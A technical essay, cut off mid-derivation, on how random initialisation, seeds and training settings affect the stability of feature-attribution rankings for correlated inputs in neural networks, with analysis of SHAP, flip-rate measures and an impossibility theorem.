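# How weight initialisation affects feature attributions in neural networks

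## Feature attributions, standard initialisation and what a random seed changes

A feature attribution is a score meant to measure how much one input contributed to a model's output. Local attributions are computed for a single case, such as one declined loan application. Averaging their absolute values over thousands of applications gives global attributions, which rank the inputs by overall importance. People mostly read both kinds as a ranked list and look at the top few entries.

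Feature rankings from neural networks are unreliable when inputs carry overlapping information. For example, the perimeter and area of a tumour carry nearly the same information, so a network can predict well from either one or almost any mix of the two. Retraining the same network from different random starting weights may change that mix and therefore the ranking.

### A model with two inputs

SHAP, a popular attribution method based on the Shapley value from game theory, can explain a single prediction of a linear model such as f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. It compares the model's output when an input's value is known with the output when it is missing. The model cannot run with a missing value, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a set of background rows, usually a sample of the training data, and averages the resulting outputs. An input's score is the change in output when its value becomes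 known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known.

Two inputs can be added in two orders. If x₁ comes first, the average output changes from w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + b to w₁x₁ + w₂m₂ + b, where m₁ and m₂ are the background means. The difference is w₁(x₁ − m₁). If x₁ comes second, x₂ is already in place, but the difference is the same because the two inputs do not interact. So the SHAP attribution of input j is w_j(x_j − m_j).

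If x₁ and x₂ are two copies of one measurement and the target is twice that measurement, any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 predict perfectly. For a case one unit above the mean, weights of (1, 1) give attributions of 1 and 1, weights of (2, 0) give 2 and 0, and weights of (3, −1) give 3 and −1. The attributions always add up to 2, because SHAP scores sum to the difference between this prediction and the average one, but the data don't determine how that total is divided between x₁ and x₂.

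Evidence that feature rankings flip between training runs does not show that one feature becomes dominant, and neither finding would show that initialisation is responsible. Suppose one run ends with weights of (1.1, 0.9) and the next with (0.9, 1.1). The ranking has flipped, though neither input dominates. It also flips between runs that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2), but there one input receives all the attribution each time. In either case, the cause could be the starting weights, the order of the training examples or a slightly different training sample, and it cannot be identified from the final weights.

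The result also depends on how SHAP fills in missing values. The calculation above draws the missing value independently of the known one, so it feeds the model combinations, such as high x₁ with average x₂, that never occur when the inputs are copies. Drawing values consistent with the known input would give each copy half the credit, whatever the weights, because knowing either copy means knowing both. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, therefore treat the background distribution as part of the definition of the SHAP value rather than a numerical detail.

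Three other methods recur in the literature on retraining. All of them reduce to something simple in the linear model:

| Method | What it computes | In the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Slope of the output with respect to each input, at one point | w_j |
| Integrated gradients | That slope averaged along the straight line from a reference input r to x, times (x_j − r_j) | w_j(x_j − r_j) |
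| SHAP | Average change in output when the input's value becomes known | w_j(x_j − m_j) |
| Permutation importance | Rise in prediction error after shuffling one input across the rows | 2w_j² × variance of x_j |

The last entry assumes squared error and a least-squares fit. Permutation importance squares the weight, which widens gaps, so weights of 1.1 and 0.9 give scores in the ratio 1.21 to 0.81. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand study image classifiers using the gradient of the logit, the raw class score before the network converts it into a probability. They don't use the gradient of the probability because it shrinks to zero as the network becomes certain.

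### Xavier, Kaiming and the library defaults

A dense layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, with one row per hidden unit and one column per input. The number of inputs is the layer's fan-in, and the number of units is its fan-out. Before training, software fills the matrix with random numbers of mean zero. The two standard recipes, Xavier initialisation (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) and Kaiming initialisation (He et al., 2015), differ only in how large those numbers are.

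Both recipes aim to keep signals from growing or fading as they pass through many layers. A unit adds up fan-in terms, so if the inputs have mean square 1 and the weights have variance σ², the sum has variance fan-in × σ². Keeping that at 1 requires σ² = 1/fan-in. Gradients travel the other way and add up over fan-out units, which by the same argument requires σ² = 1/fan-out. Xavier initialisation compromises with

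variance = 2/(fan-in + fan-out),

which satisfies both conditions exactly only when the layer is square. The argument treats each unit as roughly linear, a fair description of a tanh unit near zero and a poor one of a ReLU, which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative.

Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, go through the correction for ReLU. Given the previous layer's outputs, a unit's sum is Gaussian with mean zero, so cutting off the negative half removes half of the mean square on average. Doubling the variance of the weights restores it, and the result is Kaiming initialisation:

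variance = 2/fan-in.

This version preserves the size of the signal in the forward pass. PyTorch's *torch.nn.init* (2019) also has a variant that divides by fan-out and preserves the size of the gradients in the backward pass.

PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, uses neither of the two recipes by default. According to PyTorch's *Linear* page, a dense layer draws weights and biases uniformly between −1/√fan-in and +1/√fan-in. The confusion arises because PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.linear* calls the Kaiming routine, but passes it a parameter of √5, which describes a leaky ReLU with an implausibly steep negative slope. That setting multiplies the range by √(2/(1 + 5)), so the weights have a variance of 1/(3 × fan-in), one sixth of the Kaiming value for ReLU.

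Keras' *Dense layer* page lists uniform Xavier weights and zero biases as the defaults. The multilayer perceptron in scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, has long drawn both weights and biases from a uniform Xavier range, with a narrower range for logistic units.

The differences are easy to see in a small network. Take 30 inputs and a first hidden layer of 100 units:

| Starting weights | Variance | Standard deviation, 30 inputs and 100 units |
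|---|---|---|
| Kaiming | 2/fan-in | 0.26 |
| Xavier | 2/(fan-in + fan-out) | 0.12 |
| PyTorch default | 1/(3 × fan-in) | 0.11 |

Xavier and the PyTorch default give nearly the same figure here only because of the layer's width. With 1,000 hidden units, the Xavier figure falls to 0.044 while the other two do not change. PyTorch's optional gain for ReLU, a factor of √2, would raise the Xavier figure in the table to 0.18. Calling PyTorch's default "Kaiming initialisation" in a paper overstates the size of the starting weights by a factor of 2.4, and their size can affect how much of the initialisation remains in the trained network.

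### Identical hidden units and interchangeable inputs

Random starting weights were used to make hidden units differ from each other before they were used to preserve variance. Swapping two hidden units together with all their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. If two units start with the same incoming and the same outgoing weights, they produce the same output on every example and receive the same gradient at every step. They therefore remain duplicates as long as training is deterministic, and a layer of 100 such units can compute only what a layer with one unit can.

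Blumenfeld and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with groups of hidden units that started with identical incoming weights. Test accuracy fell as the number of distinct units fell, but adding a small amount of independent noise to the copies restored most of the lost accuracy. They then built a deep convolutional network in which almost every weight started at zero and all the initial hidden features were identical. It still reached high accuracy. They found that ordinary graphics processors, whose arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable from run to run, supply enough randomness to make the features diverge. Random initial weights are the usual way to break this symmetry, but hardware randomness can also break it.

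Two input features are exchangeable when swapping their labels leaves the joint distribution of inputs and target unchanged. This is a property of the data and does not depend on the network. Real features meet the condition only approximately. For example, perimeter and area are closely related, but one may predict the target slightly better than the other.

The symmetry between hidden units concerns the rows of the first weight matrix, and the symmetry between inputs concerns its columns. Drawing every entry independently breaks both symmetries, which probably explains why people confuse them. A programmer could break only the first by drawing the column for x₁ at random and copying it into the column for x₂. The hidden units would then all differ, but the two inputs would start with identical weights. Even then, the weights of correlated inputs that are not perfect copies would usually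 diverge during training, because the gradient of a first-layer weight is the product of the unit's error signal and the input's value, and the two inputs have different values in most examples.

Standard initialisation gives inputs unequal initial influence because each input gets its own random weights. In a network with 100 hidden units, each input has 100 of these weights, and the sum of their squares is a crude measure of its initial influence. The difference in this sum between two inputs has a standard deviation of about 20% of the average sum for Gaussian weights and about 13% for uniform weights. These percentages don't depend on the variance of the weights, so for a given distribution, Kaiming and Xavier initialisation give the same relative imbalance but different absolute imbalances. The percentages are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hidden units.

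The sum of squares leaves out the rest of the network. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output, the gradient with respect to an input is the sum, over the active units, of each unit's weight on that input times its output weight. Before training, usually about half the units are active, so with 100 units the gradient is a sum of roughly fifty random products and is as likely to be negative as positive. Two exchangeable inputs can therefore begin with attributions of opposite sign.

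### What else a seed controls

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. Papers often report that they trained, say, 50 models "with different seeds", and the phrase can cover a good deal more than starting weights. Depending on the code, the seed may also determine

- the order of the training examples and their grouping into batches,
- which units dropout switches off at each step,
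- random cropping or flipping of images,
- the split of the data into training, validation and test sets.

Woerl and colleagues write the trained weights as θ = T(θ₀, D), where θ₀ is the starting weights, D is the data, and T is the training procedure, which is itself random because it draws batches in random order. They use "initialization noise" as shorthand for the combined effect of θ₀ and T, so anyone who takes the paper's title literally will attribute to the starting weights some variation that comes from the batch order.

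The data split can matter even more. In the standard set-up of *The Attribution Impossibility*, a paper on rankings of correlated features, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give each seed its own split into training and test data, so changing the seed also changes the data. They point out this problem and check its effect using gradient-boosted trees on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 30 features and so 435 pairs of features. Rankings were unstable for 37% of the pairs when each seed changed the split, and for 23% when the split was fixed. Fixing the split therefore removed more than a third of the apparent instability. Trees have no starting weights, but the same confusion can arise in any study of networks that lets the seed choose the data.

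Two runs with the same seed can end at different weights, because the seed doesn't control all the randomness in training. For example, it doesn't control the non-deterministic arithmetic that broke the symmetry in Blumenfeld's network.

All of this produces variation between trained models, whereas explainer noise is variation in the attributions of one fixed model. It arises because exact SHAP values usually take too much computation. With 30 inputs, each exact score requires over 500 million combinations of the other features, so general-purpose SHAP software samples the combinations and the background rows. In the linear model, the attribution w_j(x_j − m_j) uses a mean m_j estimated from the background rows. With 100 rows, the standard error of that estimate is a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. Plain input gradients have no such noise because the trained weights and the input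 determine them completely.

A study that changes the model and explainer seeds together measures their combined effect. To separate the two effects, Hwang and colleagues vary one seed while holding the other fixed. They note that the separation is imperfect, because their explainer seed controls the background rows but not always the sampling of feature combinations. Which effect is larger depends on the setting. In their experiments, retraining mostly mattered more on small data sets and the explainer more on large ones. On the breast cancer data set, Caraker and colleagues found that 87% of feature pairs were unstable across 20 trained networks, compared with 11% when they reran KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, on one fixed network.

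Some tests randomise a trained model's weights to see whether its attribution map changes. They check whether the attribution method responds to what the model has learned, but not whether the maps of two properly trained models agree.

### Measures of disagreement

The flip rate describes how often two features change order between trained models, and it can be computed in two ways. Suppose 13 of 20 networks rank perimeter above area and the other 7 rank area above perimeter. The first way is to take the share of networks in the minority, which is 7/20 = 0.35. The second is to take the share of pairs of networks that disagree, which is 13 × 7 = 91 of 190 pairs, or 0.48. Caraker and colleagues call both the flip rate. They mean the share of disagreeing pairs when they derive a theoretical rate for boosted trees, and the minority share when they build diagnostic tests.

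The minority share and the share of disagreeing pairs differ most, proportionally, when the split is lopsided. If one network out of 20 disagrees with the rest, the minority share is 0.05 and the share of disagreeing pairs is 0.10. Any count of "unstable" feature pairs that uses a 10% cut-off, as the percentages above do, therefore depends on the formula. A minority share cannot exceed 0.5, but an even split of 50 models gives 625 disagreeing pairs out of 1,225, or 0.51. This is also the largest flip rate that Caraker and colleagues report from their check with fixed data.

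Neither version measures dominance, because weights that alternate between (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) have the same flip rate as weights that alternate between (2, 0) and (0, 2). To show that one feature dominates, a study has to report the sizes of the attributions within each model, for example the ratio of the largest attribution in a correlated group to the next largest.

Other measures compare whole rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the features' ranks in two models. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It counts every position equally, so it can hide changes at the top. If two models' rankings of 30 features are identical except that the first and second are swapped, the correlation is still 0.9996.

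Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-ranked features. It is usually measured with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. For k = 3, the index is 1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0 when the lists share three, two, one or no features. The order within each list doesn't affect it. Rank-biased overlap, which Hwang and colleagues also use, compares the lists at every depth and gives the top positions more weight. The choice of measure matters because, in their SHAP experiments, the Euclidean distance between attribution vectors often suggested stability when the three leading features had changed.

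The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the size of the mean attribution over many trained models, divided by the standard deviation. For image maps, Woerl and colleagues calculate one ratio for all pixels together by dividing the length of the vector of means by the length of the vector of standard deviations. A value below 1 means that the variation from run to run is larger than the part the runs have in common.

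Caraker and colleagues apply the same idea to the gap between two features. Their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the absolute value of the mean difference in attribution, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of models that reverse the usual order is Φ(−SNR), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. An SNR of 1 implies that 16% of models reverse the order, and the 13-to-7 split above corresponds to an SNR of about 0.39. Across 1,325 correlated feature pairs from six data sets, the formula fitted well for ratios above 0.5. Below that, it predicted a flip rate of 40%, but the observed average was 18%. The formula can also fail when a few seeds produce extreme attributions, which Caraker and colleagues expect in deep networks whose starting weights have a large variance. In those cases, it is safer to count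 the models that reverse the order directly.

The two ratios can give opposite results. Suppose two features have independent attributions, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 over retrained models. The SNR computed over both features together is 10, so the attributions look very stable. But the mean gap between the two attributions is zero, so each feature is equally likely to rank higher.

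## What symmetry alone proves about rankings of correlated features

Symmetry between two features is enough to show that their ranking can flip from one trained network to another. It does not show how far apart their attributions are, or that the starting weights cause the flips. Caraker and colleagues use this symmetry to support an impossibility theorem, which says that when features are correlated, no ranking can have all three properties people usually expect. The proof takes only a few lines, but it is much harder to show that real training runs meet the theorem's condition.

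### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

The theorem concerns global attributions. Write φ_j(f) for the importance of feature j in model f, such as its average absolute SHAP value. Caraker and colleagues define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to model f if it places j above k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

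(The rule that SHAP scores add up to a fixed total is also called completeness, but it is unrelated.)

The theorem's only condition is the Rashomon property, which holds if, for every pair of features j and k in a correlated group, one model gives j the larger attribution and another gives k the larger.

The proof starts with two such models, f with φ_j(f) > φ_k(f) and f′ with the opposite order. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it has the same order for f′. But if it is also faithful to f′, it must place k above j, which is a contradiction. This last step requires that a ranking cannot place each feature above the other. The definitions above don't guarantee this, so the formal version of the proof assumes it.

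Under these definitions, the impossibility result does not require completeness. Faithfulness to f requires ranking j above k, and faithfulness to f′ requires ranking k above j, so no stable ranking can be faithful to both, even if it may leave pairs unranked. A three-way trade-off between faithfulness, stability and completeness appears only under a weaker definition of faithfulness, in which a ranking may leave features tied or unranked but must never contradict the model. Caraker and colleagues rely on this weaker definition when they recommend averaging attributions over models and reporting ties.

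In the earlier example, 13 of 20 networks rank perimeter above area. Always listing perimeter first is stable and complete, but contradicts the other seven networks. Reporting each network's own order is faithful and complete, but the order changes with the network. Reporting a tie is stable and contradicts none of the networks, but leaves the pair unranked.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial order*, take the option of leaving pairs unranked. For a given prediction, they rank one feature above another only if the order is the same in every trained network, after allowing for explainer noise. For each of two regression datasets, they trained about 1,000 networks, varying only the starting weights and the batch order. Some pairs had the same order in every network they kept, so the theorem does not apply to those pairs.

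The theorem therefore depends almost entirely on its condition. In an appendix comparing their result with Arrow's theorem on voting, Caraker and colleagues themselves call matching conflicting models with one fixed ranking "trivially impossible". The important question is whether training produces conflicting models.

### Swapping the input columns

For neural networks, Caraker and colleagues argue that training can produce such models because standard initialisations, including Kaiming and Xavier, treat all inputs alike. Each feature in a symmetric group can therefore rank first in some training run, a property they call surjectivity. They give the argument in one sentence, but it is easy to spell out.

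If the entries of the first weight matrix are independent and identically distributed, swapping the columns for x₁ and x₂ produces a matrix as probable as the original. We can then compare two training runs that use the same batches, except that the second has x₁ and x₂ swapped in both the data and the starting weights.

1. Every hidden unit computes the same sum in both runs, because each input value still meets the weight it met before.
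2. The predictions and errors are therefore the same, and so are the gradients, except that the two columns have changed places. After one update, the second network is still a swapped copy of the first. This remains true at every later step, including with optimisers such as Adam, which apply the same rule to each weight.
3. At the end of training, the second network gives x₁ the attribution that the first gave x₂, and vice versa.
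4. If the features are exchangeable, the swapped dataset was as probable as the original. The outcome "x₁ above x₂" therefore has the same probability as "x₂ above x₁".

If ties have probability t, each order has probability (1 − t)/2. Both orders can therefore occur unless a tie is certain.

This argument does not depend on the variance of the starting weights, so it holds for Kaiming initialisation, Xavier initialisation and the PyTorch default, and would still hold if all the weights were multiplied by ten. It therefore gives no reason to expect more flips, or larger gaps, under Kaiming than under Xavier. The weights don't have to be independent, as long as swapping two columns leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as it does for random orthogonal matrices. The argument would fail for a scheme that deliberately gave x₁ larger starting weights than x₂.

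Symmetry alone does not show that initialisation causes the ranking flips. The same reasoning applies to ordinary least-squares regression, which has no starting weights. Over repeated datasets, each of two exchangeable features is equally likely to receive the larger coefficient, and all the variation comes from the data.

### Ties and the size of the gap

Caraker and colleagues state that their network result holds "whenever training dynamics produce a dominant feature per group". They call a feature dominant if its attribution exceeds those of the other group members by any margin, so a feature with an attribution of 1.001 would dominate one with 0.999. For a group of two, the condition therefore requires only that the attributions aren't tied, which is much weaker than requiring one to be clearly larger.

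The paper also argues that exact ties have probability zero, because the correlation measured in a finite sample is almost surely irrational and a model's use of each feature varies continuously with that correlation. Caraker and colleagues call the argument informal and say what a rigorous proof would need. As it stands, it has a gap, because a quantity can vary continuously and still equal zero over a whole range.

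Ties can have positive probability. A narrow ReLU network with random biases, for instance, can start with every hidden unit inactive on every example. Its hidden weights then receive no gradient, and both inputs keep an attribution of zero. This is extremely unlikely in a wide network. Ties are far more common in the paper's simplified model of gradient boosting, where any given pair in a group of five features ties in 60% of models. With such ties, each order has a probability below one half, but both orders can still occur unless a tie is certain.

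Even without ties, symmetry barely constrains the size of the gap. It requires only that the distribution of φ₁ − φ₂ be centred on zero. That distribution could have one narrow peak at zero or, if one feature receives nearly all the attribution in each run, two peaks far from zero. Distinguishing these cases requires analysing how training changes the weights or measuring trained networks.

### One dataset or many

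Caraker and colleagues say that retraining with a different seed reverses the ranking of two collinear features 50% of the time, but the symmetry argument does not establish this for a fixed dataset. The argument swaps the data as well as the weights, while retraining on the same dataset redraws only the weights and the other random choices of training. A finite sample from a symmetric distribution is almost never symmetric, so one of the two features will fit the target slightly better by chance, and that advantage is present in every run.

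Least squares gives the clearest example. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂ plus noise with variance 1, both features have variance 1, and their correlation ρ is 0.98. With n rows and noise variance σ², the difference between the two fitted weights has a mean of zero and a variance of

2σ² / (n(1 − ρ)).

With 500 rows, the variance is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.45, so a typical dataset might give weights of 1.22 and 0.78. The squared error has a single minimum, so gradient descent reaches these weights from any starting point if it runs for long enough. The ranking would therefore be the same for every seed, even though a new dataset would reverse it half the time.

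Networks can fall anywhere between these extremes. Let p be the share of seeds for which x₁ ranks above x₂ on one fixed dataset, and ignore ties. Swapping the two features in the dataset changes p to 1 − p, so the average of p over datasets is one half. Two networks trained independently on the same dataset disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over datasets, this is

1/2 − 2 × Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of p from one dataset to another. If p is 0.5 for every dataset, the flip rate is 50%. If it is 0.8 for half the datasets and 0.2 for the other half, the flip rate falls to 32%. If it is always 0 or 1, as in the regression example, there are no flips at all. Symmetry alone does not determine which of these is correct.

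Caraker and colleagues call a training algorithm symmetric if training on the swapped dataset produces the swapped model, in distribution. In their proof, they conclude that both orders are equally likely, but this follows only after averaging over datasets. On a single dataset, the Rashomon property can fail for the models that training produces.

Models with the opposite order still exist, and they may predict almost as well. In the regression example, moving the weights from (1, 1) to (1.71, 0.29) or (0.29, 1.71) raises the expected squared error by only 2%. Caraker and colleagues prove more generally that such pairs of near-optimal models exist when the loss is smooth and has a single well-defined minimum at which both features matter equally. They conjecture that the result extends to very wide networks. However, training will not necessarily find a good model with the opposite order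 just because one exists. Gradient descent on the regression problem, run to convergence, stops at one of these two points only if the sample happens to put the minimum there.

In the paper's boosted-tree experiments on fixed data, all 50 seeds produced identical rankings when every tree used all rows and features. Randomly subsampling rows caused some rankings to flip, but fewer than when each seed also changed the data split.

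The paper also reports two flip rates for simulated groups of five features with a correlation of 0.9. The rate was 48% in an experiment with 20 features and 2,000 rows, but 18.7% in another with 10 features and 1,000 rows. The choice of flip-rate formula cannot explain this gap, because switching from the minority share to the share of disagreeing pairs at most doubles the rate. Holding the data fixed within each trial could produce such a gap, but the paper does not explain the difference.

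The 50% figure also requires the features to be equally useful, which correlation does not guarantee. In another simulation with boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues varied the difference between the true coefficients of two correlated features. At a correlation of 0.5, a difference of 0.2 eliminated the flips. At 0.99, the flip rate was 48% even with a difference of 1.0. Their results for a correlation of 0.9 conflict. With a difference of 0.2, the flip rate is 48% in one table and zero in a follow-up experiment. It is therefore unclear how unequal two features must be for their ranking to be stable.

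The same authors found no unstable pairs in real data from the loan company Lending Club, although the correlation between a borrower's age and the length of their credit history was 0.86. They conclude that instability requires both high correlation and similar importance. Their abstract states less carefully that ranking collinear pairs "reduces to a coin flip".

### Ratios for other model classes

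Caraker and colleagues estimate how strongly one feature dominates in three other model classes. In gradient boosting, each tree corrects the errors of the previous trees, so the feature chosen first can keep its lead. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), presents experiments supporting this mechanism. In the simplest version of the theory, the leading feature's attribution is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of another group member, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In simulations, the corresponding ratio of split counts was only 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. For lasso, a regression method that sets some coefficients to zero, Caraker and colleagues give an infinite ratio because they assume that lasso keeps exactly one feature per group. In practice, lasso often keeps several moderately correlated features. Random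 forests train their trees separately, so the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. For neural networks, Caraker and colleagues give no formula and list the ratio as "model-dependent".

### What the Lean proofs cover

Caraker and colleagues checked their theory in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. They report 305 theorems and lemmas derived from 16 axioms. The impossibility theorem uses none of these axioms but assumes the Rashomon property. The proof therefore shows that the theorem's conclusion holds if models disagree about a pair of features, but not that trained networks disagree. Likewise, the proof that each order has probability one half assumes symmetry and no ties.

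The axioms with empirical content mostly describe boosted trees. For example, one axiom is that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. The paper gives an artificial case with four features and four models that satisfies all the axioms about models and attributions. This shows that these axioms do not contradict each other, but not that they are true of real models. On the breast cancer data, the ratio of importance to split count had a standard deviation of 35% of its mean for trees with one split and 66% for trees of depth six. None of the axioms describes gradient descent or the starting weights of a network.

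The formal check was still useful because it exposed two contradictions in an early version of the axioms that informal review had missed. AI agents then expanded the work from 49 theorems to 305 in a single session. Lean checks every proof, so it does not matter who or what wrote it. A person still has to check that each formal statement matches the English claim it is supposed to represent, because Lean cannot.

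## Theory of dense networks: how an initial difference between two inputs survives training

Caraker and colleagues compare symmetry breaking in neural networks to the head start that one feature can gain in gradient boosting. The comparison is loose. When two inputs to a dense network are identical, training leaves the initial difference between their weights unchanged. When the inputs are strongly correlated but not identical, training removes the difference, but often so slowly that much of it remains when training stops.

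### Two copies of one input

Suppose a dataset records a length in both inches and centimetres. After standardisation the two columns, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every row. Hidden unit i of a dense first layer computes a sum h_i that includes W_i1 x₁ + W_i2 x₂. For a single example with loss L, the gradient of each weight is

∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂h_i) × x_j,

a formula that *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?* (2019) uses to explain why duplicate hidden units drift apart. Duplicate inputs don't drift apart. The first factor is the same for every input to the unit, and x₁ equals x₂, so W_i1 and W_i2 have the same gradient on every example. Every step moves them by the same amount, and the difference

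D_i = W_i1 − W_i2

keeps its starting value throughout training.

This result holds for any activation function, any number of later layers, any batch order and any learning rate, as long as the copies enter the network only through the dense layer. Momentum makes no difference, because weights with the same gradient history have the same momentum. Dropout on hidden units would also preserve the result, but dropout on the inputs would break it by sometimes removing one copy and keeping the other.

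Adam also preserves the difference. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Both averages depend only on that weight's own gradients, so W_i1 and W_i2 still take identical steps.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) find in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* that Adam largely erases the effect of the starting weights' scale. This need not conflict with the result above, because their explanation concerns a different quantity. In a network with two weights and output abx, gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps) keeps a² − b² constant, while Adam does not. The weights a and b are in different layers and have different gradients, whereas the weights of two copies of an input have the same gradient.

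### The symmetry behind the result

In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) prove that if some continuous change to the weights never affects the loss, then under a mild condition gradient flow conserves a corresponding quantity. In a classifier's last layer, for example, adding the same constant to all the weights that leave one hidden unit doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so gradient flow conserves the sum of those weights. The theorem also applies to copied inputs, although the paper doesn't discuss them. Adding a constant to W_i1 and subtracting it from W_i2 doesn't change the loss, so the difference W_i1 − W_i2 is conserved for each hidden unit i.

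Not every symmetry gives a conserved quantity. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) describes a small two-layer linear network with four independent symmetries but only three conserved quantities, because one of the symmetries, a rotation, adds no new conserved quantity. A shift in a fixed direction, like the one for copied inputs, always gives a conserved quantity.

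Most lists of conservation laws nonetheless omit the difference between copies, because researchers usually require a law to hold for every possible dataset. D_i is constant only because this dataset contains a copy. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) defines conservation for one given dataset separately from conservation for any dataset, and uses the word "law" only for the latter. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) defends the stricter requirement as a way to isolate the effect of the architecture and the optimiser.

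D_i is also more robust than most conserved quantities. According to *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023), steps of finite size generally disrupt exact conservation. A squared quantity such as a² − b² gains an error proportional to the square of the learning rate at every step. D_i has no such error because it is the difference between two weights that change by the same amount at each step.

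### From weights to attributions

Take a linear network with one hidden layer and output weights v_i. The coefficient of input j is the sum over hidden units of v_i W_ij, so the gap between the coefficients of the two copies is

Σ v_i D_i.

Training changes the output weights but leaves each difference D_i at its initial value. The gap after training therefore depends on both the trained output weights and the initial differences, and it can be larger or smaller than it was at the start.

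Its distribution over seeds follows from a short calculation. On data where x₁ = x₂, the network's output depends on the sums W_i1 + W_i2 and not on the differences. If the starting weights are independent Gaussians with variance σ², the sums and the differences are statistically independent, so the trained output weights contain no information about the D_i. Given those output weights, the gap has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

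2σ² Σ v_i².

When the two inputs are exact copies, the distribution in this network therefore has a single peak at zero, which makes a near-even split the most likely outcome. Symmetry alone could not establish that there is only one peak, or that it is at zero. A lopsided split occurs only when the spread is large.

The same calculation covers ReLU networks if the attribution is the input gradient. A ReLU unit contributes only when it is active, and the D_i do not affect which units are active when x₁ = x₂. The sum in the variance then runs over only the active units. Integrated gradients behave the same way if the reference input also has equal values for the two copies. SHAP is harder to analyse because it usually feeds the network cases in which the two copies differ. The D_i then help determine which units are active, and the training data contains no such cases.

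Because different cases activate different units, within one network x₁ can have the larger gradient for some cases and x₂ for others. Averaging absolute attributions over many cases partly evens out these differences, so the global gap between the two inputs is usually smaller than the gaps for individual cases.

When two inputs are exact copies, the starting weights are the source of the disagreement between seeds. Batch order can slightly alter the output weights but not any D_i. In a model with no hidden layer, initialisation fixes the gap between the two inputs' weights.

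### Weight decay

Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, shrinks every weight towards zero by subtracting ηλ times its value at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay setting. The two copies still have equal loss gradients, which cancel in the difference, so each step multiplies D_i by (1 − ηλ).

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, weight decay shrinks the initial difference by one part in 100,000 per step. After 10,000 steps, or 100 epochs on 5,000 rows in batches of 50, about 90% of the difference remains. Halving it would take about 69,000 steps. Momentum of 0.9 makes the decay roughly ten times faster, which would leave about 37% after 10,000 steps.

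Kunin and colleagues derived the same exponential decay for their last-layer sums and tested it on VGG-16, an image classifier, trained for 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet. The measured sums followed the predicted curves almost exactly. The prediction depends only on the starting value, the decay setting and the training time, not on the images.

For AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, the factor is again (1 − ηλ). *Straight to Zero* (2025), following work by Wang and Aitchison, describes 1/(ηλ) as the rough number of steps over which AdamW averages its updates. With the λ of 0.1 that the paper gives as typical for training language models, and a learning rate of 0.001, that would be 10,000 steps. The original Adam with an L2 penalty has no such simple rule, because it divides the penalty, like the rest of the gradient, by the gradient's recent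 size.

Das and colleagues provide indirect evidence that how much of the initialisation survives training depends on the product of decay and learning rate, added up over training. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 images from many starting scales and measured how much test accuracy varied between scales. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128, accuracy varied by 17.4 percentage points at a decay setting of 0.001 and by less than 1 point at 0.005. Allowing for the falling learning rate in those runs, the same schedules would leave about 63% of the difference between two copied inputs at the lower decay setting and about 10% at the higher one.

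A well-tuned image-training recipe removes far more of the initial difference. Das and colleagues also tested one with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005 over 200 epochs, and the spread between starting scales fell to zero. With those settings, less than a millionth of a column difference would survive. A small network trained for a few thousand steps on a table of patient records, with little or no weight decay, would keep nearly all of the difference.

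Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, measured how explanations changed when they retrained networks on altered data. On a World Health Organization dataset, agreement between the top SHAP features rose from 0.52 without weight decay to 0.67 with weight decay of 0.01, while test accuracy changed by only about one point. This fits the theory but doesn't test it, because the data changed between runs. Their own theory assumes that training always reaches a unique minimum, so the starting weights play no role in it.

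If decay ran for long enough to make the two copies' weights equal, the result would be the minimum-norm solution, the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the data. In the earlier example, where the two weights must add up to 2, the sum of squares is 2 for (1, 1), 4 for (2, 0) and 10 for (3, −1). Linear regression reaches the minimum-norm solution without decay if all the weights start at zero. From a random start, it reaches that solution plus the part of the starting weights that training leaves unchanged.

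### Correlated inputs that are not copies

Real inputs are rarely exact copies. For two standardised inputs with correlation ρ, linear regression shows what changes. Let the loss be half the mean squared error, and write ŵ₁ and ŵ₂ for the least-squares weights. The gradient for w₁ is

(w₁ − ŵ₁) + ρ(w₂ − ŵ₂),

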